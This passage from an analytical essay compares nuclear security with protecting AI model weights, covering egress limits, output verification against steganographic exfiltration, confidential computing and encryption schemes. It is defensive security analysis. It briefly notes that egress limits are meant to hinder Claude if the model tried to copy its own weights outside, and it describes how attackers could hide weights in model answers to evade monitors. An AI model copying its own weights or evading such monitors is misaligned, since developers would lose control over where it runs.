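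Counting warheads works because the total is hard to increase. Building another takes a factory and scarce nuclear material, so a government can keep a reliable record of how many it has made. The number missing is then a matter of subtraction:

missing warheads = warheads built − warheads dismantled − warheads counted

Developers can't account for model weights by subtracting the copies they find from a fixed total, as custodians can with warheads. Anyone with a copy of the weights can make another in minutes or hours without telling the developer, so the total isn't fixed. An inventory can confirm that all known copies are present, but it can't rule out others.

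Meta could have asked every approved researcher to confirm that they still had their copy of LLaMA and that its checksum was correct. All of them could have truthfully said yes, including anyone who had passed the files on. At Minot, by contrast, an honest count of the warheads in storage on the night of 29 August would have come up six short. The Air Force's inventory method was sound, but nobody did the count.

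AI companies should still keep an inventory of their weights, even though a complete inventory is not evidence that no one has stolen them. With an inventory, companies know how many places they have to defend. They may also find forgotten copies, such as the ones Thiergart described on researchers' laptops, and can delete them before anyone steals them.

### Traces of a copy

Copying weights can leave evidence elsewhere, most directly in a read log, which records which account or program opened a file and when. The log may reveal that an employee with no reason to open the weights did so at three in the morning. But an intruder who takes over an account with routine access will produce entries that look normal. Sending entries immediately to a separate system makes them harder to edit afterwards, though it does not help if a compromised machine never reports the read.

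Network records are harder for an intruder to avoid, because copying a large model over a network means transferring a lot of data. Sending a terabyte in one day requires an average of nearly 12 megabytes per second, which could stand out. Over 100 days, the rate falls to about 0.12 megabytes per second, roughly what a low-quality video call uses. An intruder might hide that in ordinary traffic, or avoid the network entirely by carrying the model out on a drive.

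The last sign is a copy appearing somewhere it should not be. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks this way, but both leakers wanted people to have the files. A state that stole weights for its own use could run them on isolated computers for years. Searching the internet for a matching checksum would also miss altered copies. Soon after the Mistral leak, someone posted a version of the model that was no longer quantised, so the numbers in the file and its checksum were different. A watermark may survive some changes and help identify the leaker, but it cannot be used to retrieve the copy.

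A suspicious log entry or a stray copy can show that a theft happened, but finding neither is only weak reassurance unless the monitoring is very good. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has copied its weights, and its monitoring would detect half of all thefts. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance drops only to about 5 per cent. If it would detect 99 thefts in 100, the chance drops to about 0.1 per cent.

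No company knows how often it would detect a theft by the best attackers, because its records don't include the thefts it missed. It can hire people to attempt a theft and see how often it catches them, but they may be less capable than a foreign intelligence agency. The Air Force didn't need to estimate this rate in 2007 because it could count its weapons.

### Klaus Fuchs and the theft of a design

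A defender of the nuclear analogy can accept all of this and point to the secrets the Los Alamos laboratory guarded before there was a stockpile of bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the first atomic bombs there, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The laboratory still had its drawings and plutonium, so no inventory would have exposed him. By the time he confessed in 1950, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that closely followed the American design.

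The Fuchs case is good evidence that copying alone doesn't make nuclear experience irrelevant. But seals and stockpile counts are of little use against someone like him, so security depends on vetting people and limiting what each of them knows.

The comparison between weights and a design is doubtful. A design's closer equivalent in AI is the kind of algorithmic secret that Brundage doubted companies could protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues call these secrets algorithmic insights. The report draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, and lists 44 ways insights can leak. Participants thought the central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers conclude that important insights have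 no natural "size defense".

Model weights are too large to carry in a person's memory. Reciting a trillion parameters at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. A spy like Klaus Fuchs could leave an AI company with its best training methods in his head, but to take the model he would need a machine to copy it and a way to get the data out. RAND's weight-security framework can therefore require, as early as SL2, that weights stay on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to isolate insights in the same way, because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

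Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen bomb design. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb. A thief with a finished model needs no further research and can use it as soon as they have enough computing power. That requirement may stop a lone criminal who has stolen a very large model, but not a state or a company with its own data centres.

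A stolen training method takes more work to exploit than stolen weights but may be worth more in the end. A rival needs data, engineers and a great deal of computing power to use the method, but can then apply it to one generation of models after another, whereas stolen weights are a single model that will eventually fall behind. Someone who studies stolen weights may also be able to work out some of the techniques behind them.

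These differences affect how much security should intrude on people's lives. At the highest level of protection for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Such measures make some sense when employees carry the secret in their heads, though even then the experts disagreed about whether the benefits justified the harm to productivity and working life. The case is weaker for weights. Coercion and bribery remain a danger, but a researcher at home or on holiday does not have the model unless they have obtained a copy from a machine.

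## Limits on outgoing data in place of an inventory check

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check can't detect it, and a company has to watch outgoing data instead. Weights are much larger than most of what an AI company's computers need to send out, so an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time, can slow their theft. An intruder may still copy the file within minutes inside the system, but getting the copy out can take days or months.

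### Anthropic's controls and the draft SL5 cap

Anthropic announced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the 100 or more security controls in ASL-3 were common practice at other careful companies, but Anthropic singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting weights. With these controls, security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic that suggests a theft. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

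The full account, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the control as experimental. Before engineers could limit outgoing data, they had to find out what was leaving and why, which also helped them detect and respond to other problems. Anthropic added that it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems, and that limiting outgoing data was a step in that direction.

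In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made removing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Employees watch for computing jobs that use an unusual amount of outgoing bandwidth. The company also expects the limits to hinder Claude if it ever tries to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

Anthropic's August report still listed limits on outgoing data among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, and its public descriptions of the limits don't give the rate allowed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company withholds some details to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't judge the limits without knowing the rate.

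Thiergart and colleagues go further in the draft SL5 standard. They would keep weights in a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of a network where systems may use protected weights directly, and use hardware to cap the data leaving it. An intruder who takes over a computer may be able to change a software limit, but should not be able to raise one built into the equipment at the boundary. The draft also calls for monitoring, but the cap is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

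That requirement is much harder to meet than Anthropic's. Anthropic's limit is meant to expose thieves, so it only has to delay them until staff notice and respond. The draft's cap has to be low enough to stop a thief nobody ever notices. The draft leaves each company to choose a rate that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

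### Radiation detectors at nuclear sites

Sites that hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium also check what leaves. People and vehicles pass through exit detectors that respond to the gamma rays and neutrons the material emits. A thief cannot switch this radiation off but can block some of it with heavy shielding, so sites often use metal detectors as well.

An egress limit can only count bytes, whether they belong to a stolen model, a backup or a customer's answer, because encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data. A limit low enough to stop a thief therefore also holds up everyone else's data, whereas a radiation detector can stop the one employee carrying plutonium and let thousands of others go home.

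The draft's hardware cap is closer to the Air Force rule that only the larger openings in certain storage areas need alarms. Both rely on the asset or the thief being too big to fit through the opening. A small opening does stop an intact warhead, but a thief can send a file through it in millions of pieces and reassemble them perfectly on the other side.

Bulk nuclear material can also be stolen in small amounts. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, a little at a time. The plant's accounts allowed for small losses during processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance. Stricter accounting could still have exposed him, but an egress limit has no inventory check to back it up.

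### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs follows from a simple formula:

time to leave = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

Sending one terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. A file one-tenth the size takes one-tenth as long.

| Outgoing rate | 100 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 56 hours |
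| 1 megabyte per second | 28 hours | 12 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 12 days | 116 days | 231 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |

The formula uses the size of what the thief sends, which may be smaller than the file on the company's server. Researchers reported in January 2026 that a thief could compress stolen weights substantially before sending them. A company therefore has to set its limit based on the smallest version of the model still worth stealing. That version could be a less precise copy, like the leaked Mistral model that people were delighted with.

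A limit on outgoing data has to apply to the combined rate across every route out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 100 kilobytes per second, they could all stay within it and still send a gigabyte per second in total, or a terabyte in about 17 minutes.

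How long a limit on outgoing data must delay a theft depends on what the company expects to happen in the meantime. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that an incident team may be able to stop, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the end. A month's delay is ample if the company can reliably detect a theft within a week, but a limit meant to work without detection has to delay the theft for years.

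### The data that has to leave

A company can't set its limit on outgoing data below the traffic its customers need. Suppose it serves 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each. That is about 400 kilobytes per second, or 35 gigabytes a day. A thief using all of that capacity would copy out a terabyte in about 29 days.

Rinberg and colleagues, citing RAND's 2024 report, write that hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. In their example, a provider has a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, enough to carry the model out in about a day. At four bytes per token, that traffic equals nearly three million tokens per second.

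RAND's experts disagreed about whether rate limits could work without harming legitimate use. The answer depends largely on how the company uses its model. If the model's outputs add up to its own size within a day, as in the example from Rinberg and colleagues, a limit that allows normal business gives very little protection. If a small research team uses the model and sends out a gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take almost three years to extract at that rate. The sceptics therefore have the stronger case when the model runs a popular public service, but the advocates do when it is used for internal research.

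Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume in their draft that protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they call for other controls if they aren't. The assumption suits their intended setting, a company that uses its best model mainly to automate its own research on a network with no outside connections. Data leaving the enclave goes first to the rest of that isolated network, so a thief would also have to get it out of the network.

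The draft also suggests ways to reduce the flow of outgoing data. Engineers can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. They can send out only a model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or combine many results into a summary. A powerful model could also send out a general plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out.

These measures would probably be necessary. With a cap of 10 kilobytes per second, sending out a terabyte would take more than three years, but the cap would also limit output to about 2,500 tokens per second. Fifty AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each would use all of it. A company that wants thousands of agents doing research would have to keep nearly everything they write inside the enclave. Yet under the draft, the experiments run by AI models take place outside the enclaves, so the instructions for those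 experiments have to cross the boundary.

Training in several places at once is harder still, because the sites must regularly exchange large updates to the weights. The draft requires any transfer above the limit to go on encrypted physical media, perhaps once a day, and acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible. Two people can escort and count encrypted drives, so the nuclear rules are useful here. Following them can show that a drive arrived, but not that nobody copied it beforehand.

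A company with a public service could also divide its traffic among several sites. If ten sites each handled a tenth of the 400 kilobytes per second, a thief who controlled only one would need about 290 days to remove a terabyte. But the thief would then have ten sites holding the weights to choose from, and the benefit would disappear if the same weakness gave access to all ten.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

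Egress limits let normal answers through, so an attacker may try to hide the weights inside them, a technique called steganography. Simple filters can catch crude attempts by looking for long strings of numbers or for text to which a language model assigns low probability. A more careful attacker could write natural-sounding answers and hide data in the choice between equally plausible words.

Rinberg and colleagues designed a way to detect this. They treat the theft as a game in which the attacker completely controls the inference server, the computer that runs the model. An outside accomplice can send any prompts and choose the settings. The attacker is given a random string of bits, which represents the weights, and must pass it to the accomplice through the model's answers. A program called the warden inspects those answers. The attacker wins if the accomplice recovers the whole string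 and the warden does not flag any of the answers.

The defence relies on the way software chooses each token of a model's answer. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Another computer using the same model, prompt and seed should nearly always choose the same token. The company therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. The server can process a finished answer in one pass, which is considerably more efficient than generating it one token at a time.

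Computers that haven't been tampered with can still sometimes produce different results, because they round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. In the researchers' experiments, these differences could have changed the choice for only about 2 per cent of tokens. The verification server has to tolerate them, and an attacker can hide data without raising a flag only at the tokens where they could occur. The attacker can convey one bit by choosing between two tokens the server would accept, but nothing where it would accept only one. An answer of 100 tokens would then have room for about two bits.

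The researchers tested the method on four openly available models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then counted the tokens that the verification server would have accepted at each point and calculated the most data any attacker could have hidden, without staging any thefts. This is a good test because it doesn't require guessing how a clever attacker would behave.

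For the largest model, an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing traffic to carry stolen data, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. In the example of a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

If the same result held for the company that serves 400 kilobytes per second, a thief could extract only 2 kilobytes per second and would need almost 16 years to take a terabyte. A version of the model one-tenth the size would take about 19 months. These figures may be too optimistic because the test used ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find unusual ones that leave more room for hidden data. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones they tested.

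False alarms are another difficulty. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, while its introduction gives 0.01 per cent. If the company checked all 100,000 tokens per second, it could get up to 1,000 false flags per second at the higher rate and would get 10 at the lower one. The scoring method also rated about one in a thousand honest tokens from the largest model as maximally suspicious. The researchers reduced this problem by also checking whether each token was among the model's most likely choices.

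A company can check a random sample of its outgoing messages instead of all of them. A company that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages. If one in a hundred contained hidden data, a random sample of one in 5,000 would include about 1,000 messages with hidden data. The sample has to be secret, since an attacker who knew which messages the company would check could hide data in the others.

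The method also assumes that nobody can alter the logs, that every outgoing message answers an incoming one, and that the attacker can't get data out another way, such as by stealing a drive or signalling through the timing of messages. Most importantly, it assumes that the verification server has not been compromised. An attacker skilled enough to take over the inference servers may well try to take over that one too, and the researchers consider this one of the main challenges. They suggest running the verification server on separate hardware and software, perhaps with almost no network connection.

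Of all these controls, output verification is the most like a radiation detector, because it looks for something in the traffic that a thief cannot easily remove. But it only detects departures from what the model should have written, so it doesn't help with backups or other files. A flag also doesn't stop a message by itself. Rinberg and colleagues write that the scheme "does not prevent model weight exfiltration and rather only detects steganographic messages". The company has to decide whether to investigate, slow down a suspicious user, or hold each answer until it passes. Holding answers would turn detection into prevention, but only if the company checked every answer before sending it.

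### Distillation

Output verification passes honest answers, which are what a rival needs to train an imitation by distillation. Distillation also needs very little data relative to an egress limit. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic defined a successful attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in the rival's model, according to ai.rud.is. Even if each transcript contained 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 400 megabytes, which could be sent out in 17 minutes at 400 kilobytes per second. The US government was already treating distillation as a security problem before its agencies accused China-based firms of it in September 2026. Bluhm (2026), in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*, notes that a presidential memorandum in June directed US national security leaders to protect advanced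 AI systems against it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Anthropic's main technical defence is to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. It shows users a summary of a model's reasoning, and for Fable 5 it also paraphrases some of the text the model writes between tool uses. Models that the company trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. It also expects that if they succeed, rivals who can no longer learn enough from the answers will have more reason to steal the weights.

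## Serving an encrypted model from thousands of accelerators

Limits on outgoing data only slow a thief who has already reached the weights. Many US nuclear weapons contain a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that still works after a theft. Encryption offers similar protection for model weights, because a stolen file is useless without its key. But a company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a popular model runs on thousands of accelerators at once.

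### A lock inside the weapon

In the early 1960s the United States kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries such as Greece and Turkey, with only token American guards. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, quotes an account of a visit to an airfield in Germany where a plane loaded with working nuclear weapons stood ready for take-off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only evidence of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one of the visitors, Agnew, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

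That was good advice, since a disabled bomb is safe whoever has it. President Kennedy ordered technical controls for the roughly 7,000 weapons the United States had dispersed to NATO commands, and the permissive action link eventually became the standard control. Its codes grew from four digits to twelve.

The military keeps the codes away from the weapons. Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of the laboratory that designs the links, describes equipment at headquarters and bases that lets custodians lock, unlock and recode the links inside the weapons. Maintenance crews need codes too, so the designers had to keep someone who unlocked one bomb to change its battery from learning a master code for all of them. US systems now use public-key cryptography for this. The master code can yield the code for a single weapon, but nobody can work out the master code from that weapon's code.

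A thief with a weapon but no code could try to guess it. Twelve digits allow a trillion codes, and a computer making a million guesses a second would get through them in under 12 days. Later links therefore disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Tampering can also set off mechanisms that ruin parts the weapon needs for a nuclear explosion. The designers aimed to stop a thief who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory, but not the code.

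People have handled the codes less carefully than engineers designed the locks. According to Bruce Blair, a critic of US nuclear command, Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say this was true of only one kind of code.

### What encryption protects

An encrypted weight file in storage has a stronger lock than a warhead. A modern 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for a thief to search even if nothing limits the number of attempts. A file can't enforce such a limit because it can be copied. Nuclear planners assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs to get one working, but a thief who ruins one copy of a file can simply use another. A stolen backup or a drive lost in transit is still useless to a thief as long as the company keeps the key somewhere else.

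The lock on a warhead opens shortly before a single use, which destroys the warhead, but a model has to be unlocked for every answer, often for months on end. Ordinary chips need the actual values of the weights to do the model's arithmetic, so the software has to decrypt them. Anyone who copies the decrypted weights can run the model without a key.

### From the stored file to the answer

Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a sentence. Most of the handling of the weights takes place before the question arrives:

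1. The weights sit in storage as an encrypted file.
2. A server starts up and requests the key from a separate key service, which checks that the server is entitled to it.
3. The server's main processor, called the host, decrypts the file and sends the weights over a link to the accelerators.
4. The model is too big for one accelerator, so the software gives each of them a slice.
5. The question arrives. For every token of the answer, each accelerator reads its slice from memory, does its share of the multiplication and exchanges partial results with the others.
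6. The server turns the result into text and encrypts it for the journey to the customer.

On an ordinary server, the weights are in plaintext from the third step onwards. They pass through the host's memory and across the link, then stay in the accelerators' memory. The traffic between accelerators in the fifth step consists mainly of partial results, and the answer contains no weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that serving software loads the weights once and keeps them in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. It reads them constantly and never changes them, so a thief who misses some of the weights can copy them later.

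### Counting the copies

Suppose the model takes up one terabyte and each server has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece.

memory per server = 8 × 192 = 1,536 gigabytes

One copy fits, with about 536 gigabytes left for temporary data from customers' conversations, but two copies don't. If the company runs the model on 10,000 accelerators, the number of plaintext copies is:

10,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250

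The usable memory is slightly smaller in practice. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, put it at 183 gigabytes for NVIDIA's B200 accelerator, which still leaves room for exactly one copy per server. The arrangement of the accelerators has a larger effect on the number of copies. A two-terabyte model would need two servers per copy, which would halve the number to 625. If the company instead spread each copy of the one-terabyte model across a rack of 72 linked accelerators, it would have about 139 copies.

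A thief needs only one copy of the model. Each accelerator holds an eighth of it, but the thief can collect the eight slices from different servers if every server divides the model the same way. The servers probably also run the same software, so a flaw that exposes one may expose all of them.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights from whoever operates the machine, such as a cloud provider, and from other customers' software. In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, an Intel processor runs the model's software in a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host's operating system never has. NVIDIA's accelerators extend the protection to themselves and the links between them.

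The company needs to know that a server really has this protection before sending it a key. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. As the protected machine starts, the processor calculates a checksum of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
2. The accelerator produces a signed report about itself.
3. The key service checks both signatures and compares the results with a list of approved hardware and software.
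4. If everything matches, the service releases the key to the protected machine.

Most American warheads need an authorised code and a deliberate command, and must also sense the right physical conditions before they can detonate, such as weightlessness for a missile warhead. Attestation likewise makes access to the key depend on the state of the machine. It identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone still has to approve the programs that receive keys.

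Until recently, confidential computing had a reputation for being slow. Jain and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 20 per cent and say most models run without this protection. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, and found that it reduced the output of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 1.5 per cent on four accelerators and 3 per cent on eight. Training on eight accelerators slowed by 10 to 13 per cent.

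Most of the avoidable delay came from the commands the host sends to an accelerator, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with confidential computing. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced the slowdown to 4 per cent. Software without such changes could still lose 30 to 40 per cent of its speed. The tests covered only one server, but they suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to serve a valuable model without this protection.

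The protection closes several of the places where a thief could find plaintext weights:

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host memory during loading | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Link from host to accelerator | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | Plaintext behind access controls |
| Accelerator's arithmetic units | Plaintext | Plaintext |

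Researchers disagree about whether weights stay encrypted in accelerator memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, while Jain and colleagues say the hardware controls who may read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. Jain and colleagues are probably right. Asad and Grunseid took the security guarantees as given, and their own detailed list of what the system encrypts includes the links and the command channel but not the accelerator's memory. Either way, the weights must be decrypted before the arithmetic units can use them.

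Confidential computing therefore restores some of the protection a lock provides. Someone who steals the encrypted file or takes over the host's operating system should get nothing useful. But all 1,250 copies still exist, and their safety depends on the hardware that holds them.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues don't think current accelerators are secure enough for the highest security level. One problem is that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the protected environment in the host processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a flaw in the host processor could expose the accelerators too. The SL5 draft would have each accelerator block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt its results before restoring that access. Accelerators would also verify each other's identities without relying on the host.

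Protection against physical attacks is another gap, because commercial suppliers exclude these attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. Researchers have published several attacks in which someone with access to the equipment reads data from memory or from the links between chips. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, including in the arithmetic units, and suggest that a chip might erase sensitive data when it detects an intrusion.

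Airborne nuclear command posts carried a control device that would blow itself up to protect its secrets. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across could survive the explosion, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart. An accelerator would have to erase 125 gigabytes of weights instead of a short key, unless its memory were encrypted. Then erasing the memory key would be enough.

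The draft also describes composition attacks, in which a compromised host combines permitted operations to leak data. For example, one operation might move data between areas of memory and another might send results to the host. Both are normally harmless, but run in the wrong order they could leak weights. The accelerator can guard against this by checking that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the company can combine small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help but may be more complicated for the company.

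Companies can't add most of these protections to chips they already own. Chipmakers have to include them in the design before manufacturing begins, and developing them takes years. Under the draft, companies should negotiate early and then test a sample of the chips they receive, for instance by checking that the host can't read protected memory. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

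Outsiders also have trouble checking the existing protections. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They had to reconstruct how it worked before they could examine its security, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. Nuclear weapon systems are also secret, but competing government agencies try to break into them as part of testing.

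### CloakLM

CloakLM, a software defence that Jain and colleagues released in June 2026, works without special hardware. Serving software normally places weights in large, unbroken blocks of accelerator memory, in the same order as the model's layers. Someone who captures the raw memory can use that order to work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across two-megabyte pages of memory, which it can reshuffle later. The serving software keeps track of the pages, so the model works as before. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the link between host and accelerator with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over the link.

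The researchers tested CloakLM on open models with 8 billion, 14 billion and 30 billion parameters. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from captured memory, but not even 64 megabytes of a model protected by CloakLM. They also simulated spying on the link, using a small classifier instead of a language model. Shuffling reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing between its two answers.

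CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers. Slower loading added 9 to 36 seconds to start-up, depending on the model, and each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Very frequent reshuffling slowed the service, but reshuffling once every 1,500 steps did not.

It delays a thief far less than an egress limit, which can add months. Copying 48 gigabytes over the link took over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. At those rates, copying the 125 gigabytes on each accelerator in the example would take a little over 20 minutes instead of two. The thief would then have the weights in the wrong order. The tests show that existing methods of sorting them fail, but a cleverer attacker might use patterns in the numbers themselves, since each page still contains about a million two-byte weights in the right order.

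CloakLM also assumes that the host is trustworthy. An attacker who takes over its operating system, or can read the record of where each page went, can undo the shuffling. It is therefore a poor defence against hackers who enter through the company's own software, but a useful extra layer against someone who taps the hardware of a rented data centre. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and would count the defence as a success if rebuilding the model cost more than training an equivalent one, which is much the same standard as Brundage's. The weights remain in plaintext, so CloakLM does little to restore the protection that encryption provides.

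### Splitting the key among several people

Nuclear planners also had to decide who should hold the codes. In the late 1970s they worried that a Soviet strike might kill the president and every lawful successor, leaving the surviving weapons locked. They wanted commanders to be able to unlock weapons together in such an emergency, but not alone. Cryptographers call the solution secret sharing. George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented it independently in 1979.

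Shamir's method divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can restore it. Suppose a company wants any three of five executives to be able to restore a key, and the key is the number 42. Software picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and uses them to define a curve:

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

The first executive receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. All arithmetic wraps around at 101, so 110 becomes 9. The five shares are 50, 64, 84, 9 and 41. The software then deletes the curve and the original key.

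Three points determine a curve of this type. The first three executives can recover its value at zero, which is the key:

3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

The last three use different multipliers:

10 × 84 − 15 × 9 + 6 × 41 = 951

Subtracting 101 nine times from 951 also leaves 42. Two executives who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. If the first two know only 50 and 64, a third share of 84 would make the key 42, a third share of 85 would make it 43, and every other value is equally possible. The same method works for real keys, which are far longer.

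Any three of the five shares can restore the key, so the company can still recover it if two executives are ill or lose their shares. A thief has to corrupt or coerce three people instead of one. The shares could also be kept in five cities, which is an improvement on the Brink's-Mat vault, where the robbers needed both guards and had both in the building.

The SL5 draft suggests split keys as one way to enforce dual authorization for operations on protected weights. Split keys suit rare events, such as restoring a backup or setting up a new data centre, but are impractical for everyday serving. If each of the 1,250 servers restarted once a month, the executives holding the key shares would have to meet about 42 times a day. A company would instead have them authorise a key service, which would automatically release keys to any server that passed attestation.

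Even if three people approved every release, their control would end when the server decrypted the file. A commander who helps unlock a missile takes part in the decision to use it, but an executive who helps unlock a model has no say in what the server does with the decrypted weights over the next month. More elaborate methods let several people use a key jointly without assembling it in one place, but the weights would still end up in plaintext.

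### Computing on encrypted data

A company could avoid the problem if accelerators could work on weights without decrypting them. Fully homomorphic encryption makes this possible in principle. A very simple version works for addition. To have a server add 3 and 5 without seeing them, a client adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and sends 103 and 205. The server returns 308, and the client subtracts 300 to get 8.

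A language model also needs multiplication, which is much harder. Each encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, a step called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports that one refresh takes about 19 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. Its system took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, or 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, not including the time to write an answer. An H100 can read all of that model's weights from memory in about five milliseconds, so processing such a short prompt without encryption is thousands of times faster.

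The technology is improving quickly. For BERT, an older and much smaller language model, You and colleagues needed 24.6 seconds on one accelerator, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reports a speedup of about four and a half times over the same system on Llama 3, from almost 28 minutes to about six. But frontier models are far larger. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a one-trillion-parameter model would take about 53 minutes to process the short prompt on hardware as fast as eight H100s, assuming it fitted in memory.

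Both projects also encrypt the customer's prompt so that the company can't read it, but leave the weights in plaintext on the server. Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Someone would also need a key to decrypt the answers, and in the simplest design the same key would decrypt the weights.

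Still, that key could stay in one small, heavily guarded device that decrypts only answers, while the accelerators never hold plaintext weights. A thief who copied the memory of every server would get only encrypted numbers. This would be closer to a permissive action link than any other method here, though it remains far too slow for large models.

### Binding weights to particular chips

A permissive action link is part of the weapon it protects, and a company could try to tie a model to specific hardware in a similar way. The SL5 draft includes most of the necessary parts. Each accelerator would have a secret identity key, built in during manufacturing, that the host can't read. The company could encrypt the model's key separately for each approved chip. Only those chips could recover the key, and each would decrypt the weights internally.

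Unlike ordinary encryption, this would protect against a thief who takes over the host or intercepts the key on its way to the server, because the thief would also need one of the approved chips. Stealing a chip wouldn't be enough either if it worked only on the company's network, for example because it needed fresh permission each time it started. The company could withdraw that permission, much as the military can recode a weapon.

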